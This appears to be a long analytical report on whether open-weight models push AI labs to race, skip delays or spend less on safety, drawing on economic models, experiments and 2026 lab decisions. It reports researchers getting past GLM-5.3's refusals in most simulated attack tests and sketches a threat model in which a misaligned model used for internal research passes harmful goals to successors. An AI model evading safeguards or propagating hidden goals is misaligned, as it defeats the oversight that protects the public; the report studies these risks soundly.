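The effect of extra labs depends on whether each one adds its own hazard. Gan's main calculation assumes that the industry's hazard at any given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, the hurdle is about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so a fourth lab would slow the others slightly. Gan finds that total risk would still rise with every added lab up to five, because more labs would be doing risky research. In the main calculation, total risk stops rising at four labs, which already devote as much of their computing to capability research as the theory allows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more competitors make AI less safe, although in their theory the firms divide a fixed pool of resources.

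### What if every lab published everything?

Gan proves that labs would slow to the common pace on their own if they all published their capability findings immediately.

First, no lab could get ahead, so none would gain an advantage by working faster. This effect alone would reduce capability research from 50% of computing to 0.33%, and the probability of catastrophe to 12%. Each of three labs would still move too fast, because it would get the full benefit of arriving earlier while counting only a third of the hazard it created.

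Second, publication corrects this mismatch. When all three labs build on the same findings, one lab's extra research brings AI forward by a third as much, and adds a third as much hazard, as if all three had done it. Because the benefit and the danger shrink by the same proportion, the lab weighs them as the whole industry would. Capability research falls to 0.06% of computing, the same as under a common rule.

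Actual releases are very different, partly because they come late. Most of the estimates given earlier put the lag between three and ten months, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research estimating six to twelve. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that K3 had cut the gap to "a matter of weeks". That may be true of general rankings, but K3 was much further behind on cyberattack skills.

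The length of the lag matters considerably in Gan's theory. A lab that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. By the same formula, a four-month lead gives it a 40% chance, and a one-month lead gives it 35%, little more than the one in three it would have with no lead. Free models that arrive within weeks would therefore remove much more of the reward for speed than those that arrive a year later.

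Most releases also contain a finished model and little of the research behind it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders need the data and code as well as the weights to reproduce a model's training. With only the weights, they can use and study the model but may not learn how to build a better one. Nvidia's Nemotron releases come closer to Gan's ideal because they include training code and much of the data.

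Gan's result requires every lab to share its findings. The most important difference in practice is that the leading labs keep most of their research private. Firms that release their models and labs that are behind do share their findings, which the leaders can use to speed up their own secret work. Gan accepts that private research gives labs a reason to race again, and that published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom the theory leaves out.

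### What Gan's theory leaves out

In Gan's theory, labs care only about what they will own at the end. Gan leaves out their revenue from customers along the way and assumes that their computing power doubles every six months regardless of sales. This is a serious gap here because free models affect labs mainly through sales. A lab that lost many customers couldn't keep doubling its computing power, so it would slow down even if it wanted to race.

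*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers who earn something from their products in every round and compete for a large final prize. They can follow safety precautions, or ignore them and work faster. Developers gradually copy whichever approach earns more.

If the final prize is close, it matters far more than current income. In that case, if ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and carries a 33% to 78% chance of disaster, reckless developers come to dominate even though everyone would be better off with safe ones. If the prize is very distant, current income matters more, and developers can be more cautious than is best for society. This suggests another way for free models to encourage racing. They reduce what labs earn from today's products but may do little to reduce the prize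 for building the first AI that outperforms top experts.

Gan's figures also depend on choices that nobody has checked against real labs. Gan set k at 0.075 because that value makes three racing labs spend half of their computing on capability research, so the 8.3% hurdle partly reflects that choice. The theory also fixes safety research at 5% of computing and has each lab choose one research share for the whole period, so a lab can't speed up when a rival gets ahead. If AI takes less than about 13 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts, no value of k makes labs settle at the 50% share. The formula can help work out which changes would speed up or slow down the race, but its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

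### Can labs slow down together?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon said they supported it. One lab can't slow the race much by itself. In Gan's main scenario, if one lab slows to the common pace, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. A smaller prize could make them even less cooperative. When P equals B, Gan's condition implies that they would speed up a little in response to a slight slowdown.

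Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government rule. In their model, each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to one, while safety knowledge improves at a steady speed g, below one. There is no danger while both companies' AI stays within what is known to be safe. If either company goes further, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

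A company's profit grows at the rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at the rate β as its rival's AI improves. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the risk the companies would face if both raced.

| Effective hazard | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and a lasting slowdown isn't stable |
| Between the two limits | They may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
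| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety is stable, and racing at all times isn't |

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1. The limits are then 0.5 and 1.0, so either outcome is possible with an effective hazard of 0.9. Two equally advanced companies would each expect about 16% more profit if both kept pace with safety than if both raced. But a company that is slightly ahead earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it slows down and its rival races on, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. Neither company wants to slow down unless it expects the other to do the same.

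Companies keep racing when the danger is small or when each expects the other to race. Faster progress in safety makes cooperation easier. Greater patience also helps, because the worst risks of racing come later.

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss free models, but their theory suggests one way such models could help companies cooperate. If free models are never far behind, a company gains less from improving its own AI, so α is lower. With a constant hazard of 0.9, reducing α from 2 to 1.6 lowers the upper limit from 1.0 to 0.8, and permanent racing is no longer stable.

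Free models could also make cooperation harder by adding a developer that has no reason to join in. Each company keeps to the safe pace partly because it knows the other will race if it doesn't. That threat means little to a company like Nvidia, which sells chips whoever is ahead. If free models kept improving while the two companies waited, customers would no longer have a reason to pay more for the companies' models. A pause that both companies would otherwise accept might then be too expensive.

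Secrecy is another obstacle to cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can see a rival's progress only when it releases a model. A company could then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rivals responded. When the hazard is in the middle range and stays below the upper limit, cooperation breaks down if their response is delayed too long. Publishing model weights doesn't help much, since it shows what a company has finished and not what it is working on. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work would give its rivals better evidence that it was keeping to the safe pace.

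### How people behave in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to this kind of competition. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

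| | Progress | Earnings if the rival chose Safe | Earnings if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 step | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 steps | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had made more progress won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were level. But a winner could lose everything. The chance of this was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

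People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Neither result supported the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher and that those who disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

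The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the relationship was slightly reversed. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, which makes it more likely that some of them are due to chance.

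The experiment offers little direct evidence about free models. Every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize, so it couldn't show what happens when the prize shrinks or more companies join. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm other people. Its most relevant finding is that recklessness can spread. If labs behave the same way, a developer that publishes a powerful model after little testing could lead others to test less, even if that developer isn't ahead.

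Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and added versions with three to five players. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

In the larger games, adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. The effect of falling behind also varied. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, but when told to act as someone who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position.

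These results are a poor guide to how companies would respond to more competitors, because a model can make choices that look strategic without understanding its position. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could recall 97% of the rules but worked out the current state of the game correctly only 37% of the time. The lack of a consistent effect from extra players is therefore weak evidence against Gan's prediction that labs race harder when there are more of them.

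### Did labs hurry after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3?

Real release dates avoid these problems, but it is hard to separate a free model's effect on them from the effects of everything else that was happening. The most direct statement came from Sam Altman on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek R1 came out. He praised the model, promised that OpenAI would release much better ones, and added "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

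Altman openly said that a free competitor had changed OpenAI's schedule, but the change may have been small. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* quotes the next part of his post, where he said the company would mostly continue with its existing research plans. BGR expected the releases being brought forward to involve o3, which OpenAI had already shown to the public. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman had said that the smaller o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, and OpenAI released it on schedule on 31 January.

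Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a model nearly as capable as Fable 5 at half the price. The release was clearly a response to a cheap competitor, and it came before Moonshot's 27 July deadline for publishing K3's weights (*Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI*, 2026).

Even so, the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic was responding to K3. Anthropic couldn't have trained and tested such a model in a week, so K3 could have affected only the release date. Opus 5 also cost the same as the previous Opus model, which suggests that Anthropic didn't cut the price to compete with K3. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic was already releasing models very quickly. A company that releases a model about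 every 15 days will release one in the week after any given date about half the time.

Government decisions also affected the schedule. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models about a month before K3's launch. So Anthropic may have wanted a strong new product for reasons unrelated to Moonshot.

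Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it the company's first release since it asked for slower development. Outside evaluators had tested the model, and Anthropic reported better safety results than for any earlier model. The release doesn't necessarily contradict the company's request, because a lab can release models often while making smaller advances each time. For the same reason, frequent releases don't prove that research is speeding up. A lab worried about a free competitor might release a finished model sooner without doing its research any faster.

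Over a longer period, open and closed models have repeatedly overtaken or caught up with each other. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best models in early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger ones a few months later, and DeepSeek then closed most of the gap with an update. We would expect this if free models were pushing the leaders to renew their advantage. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also competing with one another, and might have released the same models at the same time without DeepSeek.

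The gaps between releases are also getting shorter because labs now use their own models to write code, run experiments and test new systems. Gan's theory assumes that this help makes research ten times as productive by the end of the 18-month period as at the start, for the same computing power. Half of the progress then takes place in the last three months. Under that assumption, releases would come faster and faster even if no company published a free model.

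## Do free models make labs less willing to hold back dangerous capabilities?

Holding back a dangerous capability protects the public only until another developer releases it. Free models can shorten that period, which weakens the case for holding back. But they also give labs a commercial reason to keep their best models private, because competitors can more easily copy a model they can use.

### How much protection does a delay buy?

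The lab in the earlier example has a new model that would earn an extra $50 million a month until free models matched it. Suppose the model is also very good at breaking into computer systems, and the lab considers holding it back while software companies fix the flaws it can find.

| | Free models catch up in 3 months | Free models catch up in 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from releasing at once | $150 million | $450 million |
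| Profit lost in a 3-month delay | $150 million | $150 million |
| Protection from a 3-month delay | 3 months | 3 months |
| Profit lost in a 6-month delay | At least $150 million | $300 million |
| Protection from a 6-month delay | 3 months | 6 months |

Suppose two labs each have a new model that would earn the same amount per month until a free model matches it, which would happen after three months for the first lab and nine months for the second. A three-month delay would cost both labs the same amount, but the first would lose everything it would have earned from the new model, while the second would lose only a third. If the first lab waited six months, it might also lose existing customers to the free model in the last three, and those extra months would add almost nothing to the public's protection because the free model would already offer the same capabilities.

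The value of the delay also depends on how long repairs take. If hospitals and power companies need six months to finish them, a three-month delay leaves some of these organizations exposed. The delay could still be worthwhile if they fix the worst flaws first.

The answer depends on how far free models lag in the dangerous capability itself. For cyberattack skills, the measured lags are four to seven months, which falls between the two columns.

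*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A closed competitor may therefore often end a lab's lead before a free model does. But that competitor can still refuse dangerous requests and block accounts, so the public keeps some protection until someone publishes the weights.

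### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each release an AI product now, or test it first and release it later. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product causes a disaster that costs the firm L, and the firm then withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after its rival enters.

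Suppose that tests are perfect, so the firms would learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't learn from testing. If the chance that a product is unsafe is λ, an untested release by one firm can expect to earn

(1 − λ) − λL

in the first period. With λ at 40% and L at 2, this comes to −0.2, so the firms would do better together if both waited. But going first also brings a larger market share later. If the two products have the same faults and both periods count equally, that advantage is worth

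(1 − λ) × (k − 0.5)

| Share kept by the first firm (k) | Value of going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | Both wait |
| 75% | 0.15 | Both wait or both release early |
| 90% | 0.24 | Both release early |

At 75%, neither firm wants to be the only one to release early, because its expected loss of 0.2 would exceed its gain of 0.15. But if one firm is releasing early anyway, the other does better by joining it, because the two split the customers and the expected loss falls to 0.1 each. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

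Free models could weaken this race, because a lab gains little lasting market share from being first if customers can switch to an equally good free model within weeks. But distillation could strengthen the race, because a model trained on another's outputs may well share its faults. In the theory, firms gain more from going first when their products are alike, since a safe product is then more likely to face a safe competitor. If the faults in the example were unrelated, the value of going first at a 90% share would drop from 0.24 to 0.14, and both firms might wait.

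The firms can also be too cautious for their own good. Suppose tests catch only three quarters of unsafe products, both products have the same faults, λ is 45% and k is 60%. If one firm releases its product, the other then learns whether its own is safe. The table shows a firm's expected earnings over both periods.

| | Its rival releases now | Its rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The firm releases now | 0.10 | −0.02 |
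| The firm waits | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases early, even though both would earn slightly more if both did. This lowers the firms' profits but doesn't necessarily harm the public. Choi and colleagues find that when a disaster would greatly harm society, it is generally best for both firms to wait.

A developer that publishes a free model may provide the trial that other labs are waiting for, since they can watch how people use and misuse the model before releasing something similar. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and so prevent further harm. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so such a trial is much more dangerous than their theory implies.

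### What the labs' safety frameworks allow

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they plan to use. Some of these frameworks take account of what competitors have released.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A powerful free model could easily trigger this clause, since users can remove its safeguards.

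Google's clause is broader. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) lists publicly available models among the things Google considers before a release. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept the same level of security for its weights that others use for similar models.

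This reasoning makes some sense, because refusing to answer a question does little good if anyone can get the same answer elsewhere. But a closed service may be easier to use than a free model that needs expensive computers, so releasing the closed service can still add to the danger. Protections could also get steadily weaker if every lab measured itself against the least careful one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor limits this risk, but Google's passage on marginal risk includes no such promise.

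*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April. Under the framework, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of its own and other companies' models, to "track how our model is performing and anticipate associated risks". This wording doesn't by itself let Meta drop a safeguard because a competitor has released a model, though the comparison could influence Meta's judgement. In an earlier version, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model if it couldn't reduce the model's critical risks. The matching sentence in version 2 refers only to a table of measures.

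Anthropic's policy is different because competitors affect its promises to delay models more than they affect its existing safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its firm commitment to stop training a model that passed a danger threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

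The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two narrower commitments to delay. They cover models that could replace all of the company's researchers or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
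- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make this kind of argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

A single careless developer close behind Anthropic would prevent both commitments from applying, because Anthropic would lack a significant lead and the developer couldn't show that its own model was safe. Free models that follow the leaders within months could therefore mean these promises have very little effect. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it plans to keep its current protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do.

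None of the four companies appears to have announced that it relaxed a safeguard because of a competitor's model. OpenAI's own rules would require it to announce such a change. Google could take other models into account in an ordinary release decision, and outsiders might never find out. The closest known case is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge, but the executive spoke of competitors in general, so free models may have played little part.

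### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which lets them find and fix security flaws without receiving the weights. Epoch AI later judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

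Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Free models probably didn't force this release, because only two months had passed and they usually trail leading models in cyber skills by longer than that. Even in July, Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as leading American models in government tests of those skills.

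Anthropic had found a cheaper option than withholding the whole model, which was to block only risky cybersecurity requests. Suppose those requests account for 5% of the new model's extra profit in the earlier example. Blocking them for three months would cost the lab $7.5 million, compared with $150 million for withholding the model. If the safeguards worked, the lab would then have much less reason to abandon the restriction because of a short lag.

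Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The company couldn't easily check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, Anthropic objected that the capability behind the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is the same reasoning as in Google's marginal-risk clause, but Anthropic used it to oppose a government restriction, and the model it named was closed. Even a lab that worries about open weights may therefore think a closed competitor makes holding back pointless.

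Zhipu launched its free model GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. GLM-5.2 was still well behind Fable 5 on general tests, so investors seem to have expected a weaker model to win customers just by being available. A lab that withdraws a model can therefore lose business to free models well before they match it, which makes holding back more expensive than in the simple calculation.

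### Pauses after Kimi K3

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong free model, in July 2026. If such models made labs unwilling to hold back, we would have expected less caution.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The two main reasons it gave were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its framework. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

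OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September, less than a month after deciding that the model might be at the Critical level. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said it had significantly strengthened its protections. It had planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, then offer them more widely for defensive work. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sold most of the model's abilities while restricting the most dangerous ones.

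On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more powerful models, some of them to alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

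The training delay may not slow dangerous capabilities much, because other labs can continue their own work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary.

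Anthropic's filing for its share sale had suggested even less willingness to act alone. In October, Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but that any slowdown in development had to be industry-wide. The November delay went further, though at six weeks it is a fairly small exception.

Many people at the labs describe the same pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor did the same. Such a pause would have to include the companies that publish free models.

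Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of its announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The rise may have had other causes, but it is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will always object to a delay.

These cases count against the claim that a strong free model makes labs give up on caution. But the delays of known length lasted only two weeks to about two months, while free models usually trail by four to seven months in cyber skills, so a lab could expect to resume sales before a free model caught up. Free models should discourage holding back most when the delay would be longer than that lag, and no lab has yet publicly held back a valuable model for that long.

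### Distillation as a reason for secrecy

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This takes much less computing than reaching the same ability from scratch. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but can't make them equal or superior.

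A competitor can't easily distil a model it can't use. Suppose free models would take nine months to match a new model if their developers couldn't query it, but only four months if they could. Suppose also that the lab earns an extra $50 million for each month that it sells the model and no free equivalent exists.

| When the lab releases the model | When free models catch up | Months of extra profit | Total |
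|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Month 4 | 4 | $200 million |
| After 3 months | Month 7 | 4 | $200 million |
| After 5 months | Month 9 | 4 | $200 million |
| After 7 months | Month 9 | 2 | $100 million |

The lab can wait up to five months and lose only the benefit of being paid sooner. Without distillation, free models would catch up in month nine whatever the lab did, and a five-month delay would cost $250 million. Distillation greatly reduces what the lab earns from the model, but it makes a moderate delay cost the lab almost nothing. This calculation leaves out closed competitors, which could win the lab's customers while it waited.

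Limiting a release to trusted customers, as in Project Glasswing, makes both misuse and distillation harder, so it is hard to tell from the release alone how much a lab is motivated by public safety and how much by protecting its lead.

The Next Web reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are possible. Moonshot may not have had time to copy much, because Fable 5 went on sale only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic switched Fable off for part of that time. Distillation could still have helped in the last stages of training, which are shorter than the main stage.

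OpenAI and Anthropic have both made similar accusations against DeepSeek. DeepSeek answered OpenAI's in material published with its September 2025 *Nature* paper. It said R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its training data came from the web and so probably included some AI-written text. The reply doesn't cover Anthropic's accusation or DeepSeek's later models.

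A model kept from the public can still be dangerous, because the lab can use it to develop its successors. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this internal use may be the more important danger. If a model with harmful goals takes over a lab's research, it could pass those goals on to later models before the public sees any of them. Fear of distillation could make this more likely by encouraging labs to keep their best models for internal research.

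Anthropic has begun to restrict internal use with a trial rule. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day delay wholly inadequate and thinks the labs should stop.

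Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 14-day and 60-day waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and the 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new AI model. Even the longer delay is only about four months, because a lab can continue its research with the previous model, which is almost as capable.

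## What do companies that give models away spend on making them safe?

Companies that give models away don't publish separate safety budgets, so the best evidence of their effort is the tests they run, the results they report and the protections they build into their models. These vary a lot between companies. Meta checked its largest free model against a written set of severe risks before releasing it, while Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting any results on cyberattack skills or safeguards.

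### What a releasing firm stands to gain and lose

A company that gives its model away benefits when many people use the model, but other people bear most of the harm if someone misuses it. Suppose a protection costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm. If the company would bear 4% of that harm, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, the protection saves it only $2 million. The company then has a financial reason to pay only if the protection also earns it at least $8 million, for example from customers who want a dependable model.

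The incentive is even weaker if attackers can remove the protection from their own copies. If the protection then prevents only $15 million of harm, the firm saves $600,000 and needs another $9.4 million from customers to break even. Society's net gain also falls, from $40 million to $5 million.

A company that gives a model away can't update or withdraw the copies people have downloaded, so it has to do most of its safety work before release. That work delays a model that may be competing with other free ones.

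Some companies that give models away have a main business to protect. Meta uses its Muse models in its own products, so a scandal could drive away users and advertisers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as reasons for generally keeping the company's most advanced technology closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta also has commercial reasons to keep that technology closed, since doing so protects its lead. Nvidia is less exposed, because customers who stopped trusting its Nemotron models would still need chips to run another model.

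The law matters more to large firms than to small ones. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption excludes the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Kitson puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover. That would be about $6 billion for Meta, which had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025. For Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million that year, it would be about $3 million, though the Act allows fines of up to €15 million if that is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act's rules and don't make firms pay for harm their users cause.

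Customers push companies that give models away to make them reliable, just as they push companies that sell models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the AI security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A business that lets an AI agent work on its files will want Z.ai to fix that.

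A dangerous skill, however, can be a selling point. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3's ability to find security flaws and launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code. Removing the skill would have made the model safer in criminals' hands, but less useful to the customers Z.ai was trying to attract.

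### What the companies tested, and when

When Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026, it explained the decision in detail. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes its operators' authority. Irregular also tested the model's hacking skills and described the tests in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

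The free Muse Spark Open came with less safety documentation when it was released in October. Meta said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's framework. It put detailed results in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Publishing the full report before release matters more for a free model, because Meta can still correct a closed model afterward. The delay may have mattered little, since Muse Spark Open was probably a version of a model Meta already offered as a service.

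On 23 July, NIST published the results of joint British and American government tests of Kimi K3, four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The tests covered only cyber skills, and four days would have left Moonshot little time to change the model.

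Moonshot doesn't seem to have weakened K3's hacking skills on purpose. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may lag in hacking because of distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of them. Such a gap protects the public only until a developer trains a model in the missing skill.

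Z.ai announced such a model, GLM-5.3, a month later. It reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, the attack-building test on which K3 had scored 32% (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had measured 57.2% on the same test for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The testers used different set-ups, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

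Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor what the model does. But people who run the model on their own computers can leave out those systems.

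The refusals were weak too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers agree about how capable the model is. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to write attack code more than twice that of its predecessor.

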